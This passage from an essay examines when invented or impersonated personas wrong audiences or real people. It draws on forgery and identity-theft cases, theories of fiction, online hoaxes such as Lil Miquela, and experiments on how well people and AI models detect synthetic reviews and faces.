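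*Awobotu v. The State* (1976) gives a clearer example of a separate invented person. Christopher Awobotu, a bank accountant, wrote a cheque for £78,000 to his own company and signed it "G. Ola Coker", the name of a fictitious customer he had apparently added to the bank's index. His colleagues knew him by his real name, and he never told them that he was also Coker. The Supreme Court of Nigeria concluded that he had played the part of a fictitious person and upheld his forgery conviction.

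The *Greever* test is whom the audience relied on, and it works well for online personas. If a real customer named Jane signs her review "Maria Lopez", readers rely on experience she actually had, but if the seller invents Maria, they rely on someone who, like Coker, doesn't exist.

Emily Hart, the MAGA influencer, is closer to Coker than to an alias, though she is a harder case because the medical student who ran her account could say he was only using another name. Her followers had never met him, and they trusted a young woman with a particular face and way of life.

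A genuine signature does not make a review honest either. In the English case *R v Donnelly* (1984), a jeweller signed a valuation of jewellery he claimed to have examined, but the jewellery did not exist. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for forgery. Ormerod and Laird argue that the decision is inconsistent with *More*, because the valuation did come from him and was only untrue. Whichever view is right, the deception was aimed at the insurers. If a real woman signs her own name to a review of a kettle she has never used, the belief that a customer who used the kettle wrote the review is false, just as it would be if the woman did not exist.

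### Offences that do require a real victim

Other crimes depend on whose identity the offender took. The U.S. federal offence of aggravated identity theft adds a mandatory two years in prison when someone knowingly uses "a means of identification of another person" without authority while committing certain other crimes. The Supreme Court's decision in *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009) depended on the words "of another person".

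Ignacio Flores-Figueroa, a Mexican citizen, gave his American employer false papers twice. In 2000 he used a false name, a false birth date and invented identification numbers that belonged to nobody. In 2006 he used his real name, but the numbers on his new cards belonged to other people. Prosecutors charged him with aggravated identity theft over the 2006 cards, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew the numbers were someone else's.

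He gave his employer more false information in 2000 than in 2006, but only the later cards could support this charge. That makes sense if the offence exists to protect the people whose numbers he used, but not if it measures how thoroughly he deceived his employer. The Court noted that Congress had put fraud with identification documents and identity theft under separate headings, although a congressional report often treated the two as the same.

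*People v Golb* (2014), a New York Court of Appeals case, involved both an invented identity and a stolen one. Raphael Golb's father, a professor, held a disputed theory about who wrote the Dead Sea Scrolls, and Golb ran an internet campaign against scholars he thought were ignoring it. Posing as "Jerome Cooper", a person he had invented, he drew a professor named Bart Ehrman into an email exchange about the scrolls and published Ehrman's replies on an anonymous blog. He then opened an email account in the name of Frank Cross, a real retired Harvard professor, and used it to send links to the blog to four of Ehrman's university colleagues, remarking that "Bart" had "put his foot in his mouth again".

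Golb treated Lawrence Schiffman of New York University even more harshly. Using the invented name "Peter Kaufman", he published an article accusing Schiffman of plagiarism. He then posed as Schiffman and wrote to Schiffman's students and deans, seeming to admit the plagiarism.

New York's criminal impersonation law applies to a person who "impersonates another" and acts in that character to gain a benefit or to injure or defraud someone. The impersonation counts concerned the real scholars whose names Golb had used, and none was for posing as Kaufman or Cooper. The court ruled that damage to a reputation could be an injury under this law, and affirmed nine impersonation counts. It rejected the counts for merely opening email accounts in the scholars' names, because an unused account does nobody substantial harm. Vogeler reports that in a later federal challenge, an appeals court upheld ten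 counts and reversed about half a dozen because the statutes were too broad.

This law is too narrow to cover the deception of Ehrman. He answered Cooper's emails believing that a man of that name was writing to him, and Golb used the answers to embarrass him. Golb deceived a real victim without taking anyone's identity.

### Who is wronged

Impersonation usually wrongs both the audience, who come to believe something false, and the person impersonated, who loses some control over what others think they have said or done. For Cock, that could have meant a demand for money. Schiffman seemed to have confessed to plagiarism, and Mia Goth seemed to be joking about her divorce. When someone presents an invented person as real, only the audience has a complaint, because no one has lost control of their name or face.

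Either complaint can arise without the other, even when the person shown is real. If an actress agrees to let a company generate her image for a sunscreen advert, she has no complaint about impersonation. Viewers may still have a complaint about deception if the advert leads them to believe that she filmed herself at home after using the cream for a month. A crude fake made without her permission may fool nobody but still humiliate her. Her permission therefore can't excuse deceiving the audience, and a label that prevents deception doesn't remove the need for her permission.

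We can't judge how bad the conduct is by counting the parties. An invented craftsman whose story persuades ten thousand people to send money may do far more harm than one forged email from a professor. An invented person can also be used to attack a real person, as Kaufman was used against Schiffman. Schiffman's complaint is about the accusation, and he would have the same complaint if a real Peter Kaufman had made it maliciously.

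#### Dennett's counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that fake people do harm far beyond their immediate audience. The summary above his article *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023) describes companies that generate them as committing "an immoral act of vandalism". In a passage reproduced in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he calls fake people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and says the law must ban making them.

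Dennett draws a comparison with counterfeit money. A forged banknote cheats the shopkeeper who takes it and also gives other shopkeepers a reason to distrust genuine notes. The comparison covers invented people as well as copied ones, because a note from a bank that never existed does similar damage. Public Citizen's *Chatbots Are Not People*, which adopts Dennett's phrase, describes the assumption that is at risk. Before machines could write convincingly, someone chatting online might doubt who the other person was, but could assume it was a person.

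If Dennett is right, inventing a customer wrongs both honest reviewers, who lose out when shoppers start to doubt every review, and shoppers, who lose a useful source of advice. Impersonation does this damage too, since an email forged in Schiffman's name gives people a reason to doubt real emails from professors. Dennett's argument therefore adds a wider group of victims to both practices, but only impersonation also wrongs the person whose identity is taken.

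General distrust also does little to explain what is wrong in a single case. One made-up kettle review has almost no effect on trust across the internet, but the shopper who relied on it has a complaint against the seller, even if nobody else ever finds out. Dennett's argument is stronger as a reason for public rules against producing fake people in bulk, because many small effects can add up to a loss that no single victim could sue over. We would need evidence to know whether trust has fallen, and by how much.

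The phrase "counterfeit people" can also cover two different false beliefs. Public Citizen includes chatbots that users know to be software, arguing that their friendly manner can still suggest a sentient mind. A user misled in this way believes the software has feelings, while a follower of the invented Ohio nurse believes a human being writes the posts. A clear label could correct the follower's mistake without changing what the user believes.

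#### Invented members of real minorities

Suppose a company invents a deaf woman who praises its captioning app. No deaf person can say the company stole her face or name, but deaf people may still object. Viewers are likely to give the woman's opinion extra weight because they assume she depends on captions, so the company has used the credibility of deaf users without asking any of them. If the app works badly and real users have complained, her praise also makes their complaints look unusual.

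The group's objection seems to have little to do with whether the woman exists, since a hearing actress with a script could do the same damage. If deaf testers had liked the app and written her lines, their community would have much less to object to, but viewers would still be wrong to think that she was a user. The objection depends on what the company makes her say and whose place she takes. Inventing a person can therefore wrong a group as well as the audience, but misrepresenting a group is different from taking an individual's identity.

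Sometimes the audience being deceived belongs to the group being depicted. The dating app Goose has been accused of using invented gay men to attract real ones, which the company denies. If the accusation is true, Goose misled gay men about who was available to meet.

#### Faces and names that happen to match someone

If a real Maria Lopez lives in Leeds, a neighbour might read the made-up review and believe that *she* recommends the kettle, even though the review isn't about her. The seller meant readers to believe that a real customer wrote the review, but would have accidentally given this neighbour a further false belief about a real person.

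How serious this is depends partly on how many people fit the details. The Scottish judges noted that "Cock, merchant in Crieff" fitted only one man. A common name and a large city fit too many people to identify any of them well. Adding a job, a workplace and a realistic face could narrow the match to one person, even though the seller has never heard of her. If the review contains something embarrassing, she may suffer much as an impersonated person would.

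A person who matches someone's identity by accident does not commit aggravated identity theft. In *Flores-Figueroa*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered someone who gives an employer a made-up Social Security number that may happen to belong to another person. The Court held that the offender must know the number is someone else's. The government had argued that convicting people without this knowledge would make offenders take more care to avoid real people's numbers, but the Court was not persuaded that Congress meant to punish people under this law who did not intend the further harm to a real person.

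The government's point has more force as a moral argument about AI personas, because their makers can produce so many of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one invented profile in a thousand resembles a real person closely enough to fool an acquaintance. If the matches are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* profiles resembles somebody is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

The chance of matching a real person at least once is 0.1% with a single profile, about 63% with a thousand, and more than 99% with five thousand. An operator on that scale can expect to match someone eventually, without knowing who it will be. That is a good reason to search for a name and face before using them, and to withdraw a profile quickly when someone recognises herself in it. An operator who keeps using the profile after she complains can no longer call the resemblance an accident.

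## Decide whether the persona is offered as fiction or as fact

Novelists describe invented people as if they were real, down to their home towns and grandchildren. Readers don't feel deceived when they learn that Emma Woodhouse never lived, but shoppers might well feel deceived if they learned that the reviewer Maria Lopez of Leeds never did. Both women are invented, so the difference must be that the novelist asks readers only to imagine Emma, while the seller asks shoppers to believe that Maria exists.

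### Why novels do not deceive

Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, compared a *New York Times* report on President Nixon by Eileen Shanahan with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, in which Second Lieutenant Andrew Chase-White potters in a garden outside Dublin in 1916. Both writers use words literally, and Searle argued that nothing in a text's wording or grammar can show that it is fiction. The writers differ in what they commit themselves to. Someone who asserts something vouches for its truth, should be able to give evidence for it, and is insincere if she doesn't believe it. These rules apply to Shanahan's report but not to Murdoch's description of Chase-White.

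Searle tests what an author is committed to by asking "what counts as a mistake". Shanahan would have been mistaken if Nixon had never existed, but Murdoch makes no mistake if Chase-White never existed. The test can give different results within one book. Arthur Conan Doyle would have made a mistake if he had sent Dr Watson from Baker Street to Paddington by an impossible route, because he was writing about the real London, but he made none by inventing Watson.

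On Searle's account, Murdoch pretends to make assertions. A man who pretends to be Nixon to get past the Secret Service is trying to deceive, but not if he does it in a game of charades. Novelists pretend in the second way, relying on conventions shared with readers that suspend the usual commitments of assertion. Searle noted that fiction would look like lying to anyone who did not understand those conventions.

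In a first-person story, the author pretends to be someone else making assertions, as Doyle pretends to be Watson. When the kettle seller writes "I have used this kettle every day" as Maria, the text looks the same, but shoppers read customer reviews as assertions, and the seller relies on that.

Other philosophers define fiction by what the audience is supposed to do. Kendall Walton starts from children's games in which tree stumps count as bears. He treats a novel as a similar prop, whose function is to get readers to imagine what it describes. Kroon and Voltolini (2011) explain in *Fiction* that for Walton this function can depend on how people use a work as well as on what its author intended. Gregory Currie puts more weight on intention. In his account, the author intends readers to make believe the content *because they recognise that intention*. Murdoch therefore wants her readers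 to see what she is doing, unlike the kettle seller, who needs shoppers not to realise what is going on.

However, imagination alone can't separate the two cases. Friend (2008), in *Imagining Fact and Fiction*, points out that non-fiction also invites people to imagine things. Eric Schlosser's account of a slaughterhouse makes readers picture skinned cattle swinging past on chains, and he wants them to believe it too. Friend also cites an experiment in which the psychologist Alan Leslie pretended to pour tea into two empty cups, then turned one upside down. Two-year-olds reliably pointed to that one as the empty cup. They presumably both imagined and believed that it was empty, since both cups had been empty all along. In the same way, a viewer can imagine the sunscreen on her own skin while believing that a customer filmed the clip.

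Whether an invented person is offered as fiction or as fact depends on whether the presenter invites the audience only to imagine her or to believe that she exists. In 1980 the *Washington Post* published "Jimmy's World", an article by the journalist Janet Cooke about an eight-year-old heroin addict who did not exist. She later returned the Pulitzer Prize it had won her. According to Kroon and Voltolini, the philosopher Harry Deutsch classes the article as fiction because Cooke did everything a novelist does. On accounts based on what the author asserts, it is non-fiction because she wanted readers to take it as fact. Under either label, she invited readers to believe that Jimmy existed.

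One clue to what a presenter intends is whether the plan would still work if everyone knew the person was invented. Murdoch would lose nothing, but the review would stop selling kettles. This is only a clue, because some invented people remain useful long after the public knows they aren't real.

### George Eliot and Betty Crocker

Mary Ann Evans adopted the name George Eliot in a letter to William Blackwood, of the publishing family, on 4 February 1857. She offered it as "a tub to throw to the whale" in case anyone became curious. Readers could tell that the name was assumed. In an 1858 letter thanking the author, reproduced in Futility Closet's *Dickens and Eliot* (2005), Charles Dickens presumed that he was bound to use whatever name the writer chose "to assume". The following April, *The Times* printed a letter over Eliot's signature, probably written by her partner George Henry Lewes,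 which objected to people prying into "what is obviously meant to be withheld -- my name". Evans and Lewes expected readers to believe that a real author had written the books, which was true, but they did not ask anyone to believe that George Eliot was that author's real name.

The pen name did mislead people about her sex. Lewes called the author "he" in a February 1857 letter to her editor, John Blackwood. The National Library of Scotland's *George Eliot and the disagreeables of reputation* dates Blackwood's discovery of her identity to 1858, but his firm's letter to *The Times* in June 1859 still mentioned a note "from him". The publisher truthfully vouched that the author existed but left readers with a false belief about her. Evans had a strong reason for secrecy because she was living with Lewes, who could not divorce his wife, and the scandal could have ruined her sales.

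Meanwhile a rumour spread that Joseph Liggins, a baker's son from Nuneaton, had written the books, and Evans heard that he had accepted money as their author. In an unpublished letter of 25 June 1859 to *The Times*, she called him an impostor if he had let anyone believe he wrote them, even "by implication of smile, shrug, or tone". If she was right, Liggins had used his own name and still deceived people about who wrote the novels, which Evans had not done by using a pseudonym.

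Betty Crocker is harder to classify. In 1921 a flour company that later became part of General Mills ran a puzzle competition and received thousands of baking questions with the entries. According to General Mills' *The Many Portraits of Betty Crocker*, the company created a "fictional yet approachable female persona" to sign the replies. Smithsonian magazine's *The Real Betty Crocker May Never Have Existed* adds that the advertising department was mostly male and customers seemed more likely to trust a woman. The department picked a signature from samples by female employees and trained other staff to copy it.

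A personal reply with a handwritten signature normally comes from the person named. By giving customers no reason to think otherwise, the company invited them to believe in Betty. Many of the women who wrote to her still debated whether she was real. When *Fortune* exposed her in 1945, 91% of housewives knew of her, and ten men had written to propose. Raymond (2024), in *Unmasking Betty Crocker*, recalls that the article shocked many of her admirers. Some of the proposals may have been jokes, but the admirers who were shocked had probably believed she was real.

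The letters were still less deceptive than the kettle review. Someone at the company had read the customer's question and answered it, so part of what she believed was true. General Mills has also stopped presenting Betty as a real person. The recipe notes in her cookbooks credit the women who sent in the recipes, and the book for her hundredth anniversary explains how she was invented. Her name on a cake mix is now a brand, though it began as a false signature.

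### Lil Miquela before and after 2018

Lil Miquela, a virtual influencer, first appeared on Instagram in 2016 as Miquela Sousa, a 19-year-old Brazilian-American model and singer. Brud, the Los Angeles start-up behind her, would not explain what she was. BuzzFeed News' *Is Virtual Instagram Star Lil Miquela Magic, Or Just Marketing?* describes her as obviously computer-generated to most people, but fans debated her identity for two years. According to WBUR's *RIP Lil Miquela*, some wondered whether she was a real model made to look like a doll with filters.

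In 2017 the YouTuber Shane Dawson asked Miquela by phone whether she was a real girl. She replied, "I'm really here, I'm really talking to you." If a human was speaking for her, that was true in a way, but it would have reinforced the belief of anyone who took her for a human model behind a filter. Brud may not have set out to make people believe Miquela was real, but it did not clearly invite them to treat her as fiction either, and it let those who thought she was real go on thinking so.

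In April 2018 a pro-Trump virtual character called Bermuda appeared to hack Miquela's account and demanded that she tell the truth. Miquela then said in a statement, quoted by The Society Pages, "I am not a human being." She said she was a robot, which was also false, because she was only computer graphics and her supposed maker, a company called Cain Intelligence, did not exist. BuzzFeed News reported that Brud had also created Bermuda.

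Miquela's confession that she was a robot corrected the belief that she was human, but anyone who took it literally would have come to believe, wrongly, that she was a robot. Most followers seem to have played along. One wished her a quick recovery with the hashtag #robotfeelingsmatter, which looks like make-believe, as in the game where tree stumps count as bears. Another asked what skin care she used, and it's impossible to tell from the comment whether that was a joke.

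A person close to Brud told BuzzFeed News that the project intrigued people because it was "telling fictional stories in spaces that are normally reserved for reality". In Searle's terms, Instagram lacks the conventions that mark the books on a bookshop's fiction shelf as fiction. Its users expect a human face to belong to a human being, so anyone who wants them to treat a persona as make-believe has to tell them it is invented.

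Photographer Cameron-James Wilson began posting pictures of Shudu, a computer-made model, in April 2017. One admirer asked how anyone could be born looking like that. *On Instagram, nobody cares if you're an avatar* (Rosenblatt, 2018) reports that Wilson began speaking publicly about his creation in February 2018 because he felt too many people thought she was real. Even if he had never meant to fool anyone, staying silent after he noticed would have kept their false belief going.

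An openly virtual character can also be used to make real claims. Searle, for example, takes the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families, to be Tolstoy's own assertion rather than part of the story. When Miquela endorses a product, her enjoyment of it is make-believe, but a claim about how well it works is not. In 2025 she announced on her account that she had leukaemia, as part of a campaign for NMDP, a bone marrow donation charity. *AI Influencer Slammed for 'Disrespectful' Cancer Diagnosis Reveal* (Chinman, 2025) reports that she explained in her videos that she had dramatised the symptoms to reflect what real patients go through. Viewers could learn something true about the disease without believing her diagnosis. Some commenters still found the campaign disrespectful, a complaint that does not depend on anyone having been fooled.

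### JT LeRoy and the "Gay Girl in Damascus"

The American writer Laura Albert published novels and stories around 2000 under the name JT LeRoy, supposedly a young HIV-positive man who had survived abuse and child prostitution. Savannah Knoop, a relative of Albert's partner, played him in public in a wig and sunglasses. The books were fiction, so Albert was not claiming that their events had happened, but she presented LeRoy's life story as fact. Established writers befriended him by telephone, and many readers valued the books partly because they thought he had lived through similar events.

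After journalists exposed Albert in 2005 and 2006, LeRoy's literary agent, Ira Silverberg, complained that people had believed they were supporting a person as well as a writer. Albert objected to the word "hoax" and described LeRoy as a veil she had needed in order to write. But the biography attached to a pen name can deceive people even when the name itself is harmless. Mary Ann Evans also wrote under a man's name, George Eliot, but she didn't invent an illness for Eliot to win sympathy, as Albert did for LeRoy.

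"A Gay Girl in Damascus" was a blog supposedly by Amina Arraf, a Syrian-American lesbian living through the 2011 uprising. That June, a post under her cousin's name reported that armed men had seized her. Thousands of people joined online campaigns for her release, and American diplomats tried to find her. Within a week Tom MacMaster, an American student in Edinburgh, admitted that he had written everything. Amina did not exist, but the photographs he had used for her showed a real person, Jelena Lecic, who lived in London and had no connection to the blog.

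MacMaster's defence was that the narrator was fictional but the facts about Syria were true. Searle's test allows for such a mixture, as when the fictional Watson appears in the real streets of London, but only if readers can tell which parts the author presents as true. MacMaster's readers had relied on the part he called fictional. The campaigners believed that a particular woman was in custody, and a woman in Canada believed she was in a relationship with her. Gay activists in Syria responded angrily that the affair had put them in danger.

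Some hoaxes leave people less angry. Rosenblatt describes the Instagram account of Louise Delage, a glamorous woman who appeared on yachts and at parties, always with a drink in her hand. The account turned out to be a campaign about alcoholism. Melanie Green, who studies media effects, told Rosenblatt that people "were fooled but they didn't feel lied to". Her followers had still believed in a woman who did not exist. The difference was that the campaign's creators always planned to reveal the truth, and the lesson about overlooking a drinking problem depended on followers being fooled first.

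### Labels that people miss

By 2019 Miquela's Instagram bio called her a robot, as Masters of Media's *Ceci n'est pas une Influencer* (2019) noted, but her posts showed a boyfriend and mentioned her Brazilian heritage. A follower who had read the bio could treat these as episodes in a story, while someone who saw a single picture might have no reason to. Currie's definition requires the maker to intend the audience to *recognise* an invitation to imagine. A company that puts its only label where it expects few people to look can hardly claim that intention. The EU's lighter labelling rules for evidently fictional works raise the same problem, since a work may be evidently fictional to followers but not to strangers. Experiments can measure how many people notice a label and whether it changes what they believe.

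A clear label can also be lost when a post is shared elsewhere. Paper magazine reported a backlash over a video in which Miquela described a man touching her during a shared Lyft ride. It spread after another user posted the clip on Twitter with the caption "I have so many questions". Regular followers knew that Miquela was virtual, but people who saw the clip on Twitter may have known nothing about her.

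On Searle's account, the maker's intention settles whether such a clip is fiction, so it remains fiction wherever it is shared, and a stranger who believes it has misunderstood it. Walton emphasizes function, which gives the audience a larger role. Friend reads him as allowing that the Greek myths were non-fiction for their first audience and are fiction for us. By the same reasoning, a clip could be fiction on Miquela's page and work as fact in someone else's feed. Searle's account is more useful for deciding whether the maker set out to deceive, and Walton's for working out what the stranger was led to believe. A maker who knows that clips get reposted can put the label in the picture itself, where it is harder to lose.

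### Natale on "banal deception"

In *Deceitful Media*, the media scholar Simone Natale (2021) thinks deception is a normal part of communication rather than a breakdown in it. He uses the term "banal deception" for the everyday illusions that media depend on. Painters use perspective to make a flat surface look deep, and nobody blames them for it. People say goodnight to Alexa while knowing that it doesn't sleep. He sees them as active participants rather than passive victims, because they use their own capacity for illusion to get something they want, such as entertainment or a device that is easier to live with.

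In *Digital media and the banalization of deception* (2024), Natale extends the idea to influencers. He cites research which found that social media users often know how much of an influencer's account is constructed, yet still feel close to the influencer and join in the fiction that they are seeing the real person. He doubts that we can always sort such people into believers and disbelievers. The company behind the sunscreen advert could use this to argue that everyone knows adverts are staged, so a synthetic customer is just one more illusion.

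Natale himself warns that banal deception may have deeper consequences than obvious fraud. He lists "obliviousness" among its defining features, meaning that people take it for granted and don't think of it as deception. This undermines the advertiser's defence, because people can't accept something they are unaware of. Kroon and Voltolini quote the psychologist Angeline Lillard's point that a pretender must be aware of both the actual situation and the imagined one, or else she "is mistaken, not pretending".

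A film-goer still sees movement, and enjoys it, when she knows she is watching a series of still images. But a viewer who learns that software generated the woman in the sunscreen advert can no longer believe that a customer filmed it, even though she might still like the advert. The advert was meant to give her that belief.

Knowing that some online personas are fake isn't enough for acceptance either. Someone who knows that pickpockets work in a market hasn't agreed to lose her purse. Many people will half suspect that the Ohio nurse is a bot and reply to her anyway. They have lost little if they would be just as happy writing to a character, but if they keep replying because they think she is probably real, the operator is benefiting from that belief.

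## Find out what audiences believe and what disclosure changes

Experiments can test an advertiser's claim that everyone knows these people are fake. Detection experiments measure how well people can tell invented faces and reviews from real ones, which helps show whether the sunscreen advert gives viewers a false belief. Disclosure experiments tell only some participants that a persona is artificial and compare their responses with those of the other participants, which helps show whether believing the persona was real made a difference.

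### Fake reviews and how to read the scores

In most detection experiments, participants see one item at a time and judge it "real" or "fake". If half the items are fake, someone who guesses by coin toss will get about 50% right, and so will someone who answers "real" every time. Researchers call this chance performance. An average of 50% means that participants' answers were no help in telling which items were fake, not that half the participants spotted the fakes.

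Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested reviews much like Maria Lopez's. They took 25 reviews from Amazon's home and kitchen category and had ChatGPT o1 write another 25, telling it to sound casual and make the odd spelling mistake. They recruited 300 adults living in the UK, told them what the experiment was about, and asked them to imagine working in Amazon's quality assurance department. Excluding 12 people with missing data, the participants judged 50.8% of the reviews correctly on average.

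They caught only 35.8% of the fakes, but they also flagged 34.2% of the real reviews, so they were almost as suspicious of human writers as of the machine. Signal detection theory has separate measures for how well people discriminate and which way they lean. If H is the share of fakes that people flag and F is the share of real items that they flag:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, where 50% is zero. Sensitivity (d′) is zero when people perform at chance and rises as they get better at the task. The criterion (c) is above zero when they lean towards answering "real". The participants' overall rates give a d′ of about 0.04, barely above chance, and a c of about 0.39, a lean towards "real".

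Most shops will have fewer fakes than this experiment did. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 study by the UK's Department for Business and Trade, which estimated that at least one in ten reviews on third-party shopping platforms is probably fake, including reviews that people write for a reward. Suppose that a shop has 1,000 reviews, that 100 of them are fake, and that shoppers judge them exactly as well as the participants did:

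| | Flagged as fake | Accepted as real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Real reviews | 308 | 592 | 900 |
| All reviews | 344 | 656 | 1,000 |

Only 36 of the 344 flagged reviews are fake. That is about 10%, roughly what a shopper would find by picking reviews at random, and the share among accepted reviews is just under 10%. Accuracy still rose from 51% to 63%, because most of this shop's reviews are real and people lean towards answering "real". Someone who trusted every review would score 90% and catch no fakes. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know what proportion of the reviews were fake.

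The participants' answers weren't random, though, because they distrusted praise. The higher a review's star rating, the more often they judged it fake, whether or not it was. Maria's five-star review would attract more suspicion than a lukewarm one, but so would a five-star review from a real customer who loves her kettle. The same habit makes people more likely to believe fake negative reviews, such as ones a competitor might post.

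Seven chatbots from early 2025 did no better on the same reviews, scoring between 35.6% and 50%. Grok-3 got its 50% by labeling every review as real. Newer models may well do better. Meng and colleagues also mention earlier work in which a model trained to spot fake reviews performed well. However, other researchers found that detectors can fail on text from an unfamiliar generator.

The experiment also measured a slightly different belief from the shopper's. Participants judged whether a human or a machine wrote the text, whereas a shopper believes that a *customer* wrote it. A customer who asks a chatbot to tidy up her review posts AI-generated text without misleading anyone about her experience. Someone paid to praise a kettle he has never seen misleads readers even if he writes every word himself. Some of the "real" Amazon reviews could have been written this way.

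### Synthetic faces

In 2022 Nightingale and Farid found that people were no better than chance at telling synthetic faces from photographs, and rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy. In 2023 Miller and colleagues found that participants judged White AI faces to be human more often than real human faces, an effect they called AI hyperrealism. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the participants who made the most errors were also the most confident, and attributes the racial difference to an imbalance in the software's training pictures.

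One explanation for hyperrealism is that synthetic faces are unusually average. The early generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one program makes faces, another tries to distinguish them from photographs, and the first improves until the second can't tell the difference. This process favours average features. Average faces look familiar, and people seem to take that familiarity as a sign that the person is real.

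Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, used faces from a later generator, StyleGAN3, to compare ordinary participants with super-recognizers, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. When participants judged one face at a time, the 63 super-recognizers caught 41% of the synthetic faces and the 61 ordinary participants caught 31%. The super-recognizers' sensitivity (d′) was at chance. The ordinary participants' average d′ was −0.49, which means they called real faces fake more often than they called synthetic faces fake.

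In a separate experiment, new participants saw two faces side by side and chose the one they thought was not real. A general tendency to answer "real" couldn't affect the results, because everyone had to pick one face as the fake. Ordinary participants were right in 42% of the pairs and picked the actual human as the fake in the other 58%. Shown beside a photograph of a genuine customer, the sunscreen woman might look more real.

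Gray and colleagues also tried a training session of about five minutes, in which they pointed out flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and gave feedback on practice faces. When judging single faces, trained super-recognizers caught 64% of the synthetic ones and performed clearly above chance. Trained ordinary participants caught 51%, compared with 31% for untrained ones, but their d′ was close to zero, so they must have rejected about half of the real faces too. The training stopped synthetic faces from seeming more real than real ones, but ordinary participants still couldn't tell them apart.

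Other attempts at training have had mixed results. Gray and colleagues describe an experiment by Bray and colleagues in which people given one of three kinds of advice were about 60% accurate, against 51% without advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison in which three training methods all improved accuracy. Teaching people to spot flaws also becomes less useful as generators make fewer of them. James Dunn and colleagues screened out faces with obvious flaws before testing 125 people, including 36 super-recognizers. Gilbert (2026), in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, reports that ordinary participants scored only slightly above chance, that super-recognizers did slightly better, and that people were confident even when they performed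 badly.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, got a very different result. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 adults judged real photographs alongside portraits that ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 had produced in July 2025, and they scored 85.2% on average. Many said they looked for a painted appearance or strange texture, and in the large group who took the test on phones, those who used these cues did better.

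The two findings are compatible, because the researchers used different faces. Amy Dawel, a psychologist who worked with Dunn, warned that people who have played with tools like ChatGPT get a false idea of how realistic faces from the most advanced generators are. A company that makes its sunscreen woman with a popular chatbot may fool far fewer viewers than one that uses specialised software and discards the bad results. No single detection rate applies to every invented face, so anyone judging a case needs to know how the face was made and, ideally, test that face on viewers.

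People's ability to detect AI-generated portraits also varies with age and device. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up using the same human data, reports average scores of 88.5% for people in their twenties and 65.9% for people in their sixties. People who took the test on phones scored 3.65 percentage points lower than those on computers. Most older people who saw an invented customer on a phone would therefore be at a disadvantage because of both their age and their device.

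People who are good at detecting AI-generated faces may not be good at detecting AI-generated voices. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) tested 172 adults aged 18 to 30 on both. Participants beat chance on each task, but there was no evidence of a shared ability behind the two. Their confidence was related to their accuracy with faces but not with voices, so a viewer who feels sure that the voice in a clip is human may have little reason to be.

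#### Whether software can do the checking

Kim, Kim and colleagues also gave the portraits to 19 AI models that interpret images. None of the 14 they tested in June 2026 clearly beat adults in their twenties, but a month later OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol scored 92.8%. Anthropic's claude-fable-5 flagged all 132 AI portraits as AI-generated, but it also flagged 22.7% of the real photographs. If one in ten profile pictures on a platform were synthetic, about two-thirds of the pictures it flagged would be real photographs.

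The models' answers were also unstable. When the researchers changed the few labelled examples given to each model beforehand, or reran the test, about a quarter of the pictures got a different answer at least once. A platform could still use such a model to select pictures for a human to check, but deleting accounts based only on its answers would be unfair to many real users.

### Profiles that ask to connect

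We would like to know what people do when a profile like the Ohio nurse's contacts them. Few experiments count how often users accept a connection request from a wholly invented person, partly because researchers would have to deceive users who never agreed to take part, as some did in a controversial field experiment on Reddit.

The closest evidence comes from LinkedIn. *Less is More* (2020) tested messages from people falsely claiming to represent a company and found that participants trusted them more on LinkedIn than by email. Participants were better at spotting messages that software had partly written, but text generators have improved greatly since 2020. *Identifying Fake Profiles in LinkedIn* (2020) explains that each user who accepts a fake profile's connection request makes the profile look more legitimate to the next user.

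Users' actions are an imperfect guide to their beliefs. Some people accept every request they get, so an acceptance doesn't prove that they took the profile for a real person. A lack of reports doesn't prove belief either. According to *The Looming Threat of Fake and LLM-generated LinkedIn Profiles* (2023), users who recognise a fake tend to cancel the request without reporting it. A platform that received no complaints about the nurse therefore couldn't tell from this whether users believed she was real.

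### Why people are less suspicious outside the laboratory

Participants in the face and review experiments knew that some items were fake and had to consider that possibility every time. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of the research, found that telling people to expect synthetic content improved some of their judgements. People scrolling past the sunscreen advert have had no such warning, and most may never ask whether the woman in it exists. Ivory and colleagues cite truth-default theory, which holds that people normally assume what they see is authentic until something makes them suspicious.

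Meng and colleagues' participants were looking for fakes and still missed 64% of them. Ordinary shoppers reading the same reviews would probably miss even more. For pictures, viewing conditions may widen this gap between experiments and everyday life. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* describes an experiment that barred phones and showed faces large enough to inspect, while a profile picture may be the size of a fingernail.

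There are two reasons to be cautious about these experiments. First, they leave out evidence that is available in daily life, where a suspicious shopper can look through a reviewer's other reviews, read the comments or search for the photograph, as Which? did. Second, when participants have to choose between "real" and "fake", someone who has no idea can click "real" and may not have formed the belief that deception requires.

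In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) told 1,601 Americans that they were taking part in a public opinion survey and showed each of them a policy message written by GPT-4o. Some participants saw no information about the author. When asked afterwards, 39% of this group thought a human had written the message, although nobody had told them so. Another 31% thought an AI had written it, and the rest were unsure. The question itself may have prompted some of the doubt.

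### Virtual influencers against human ones

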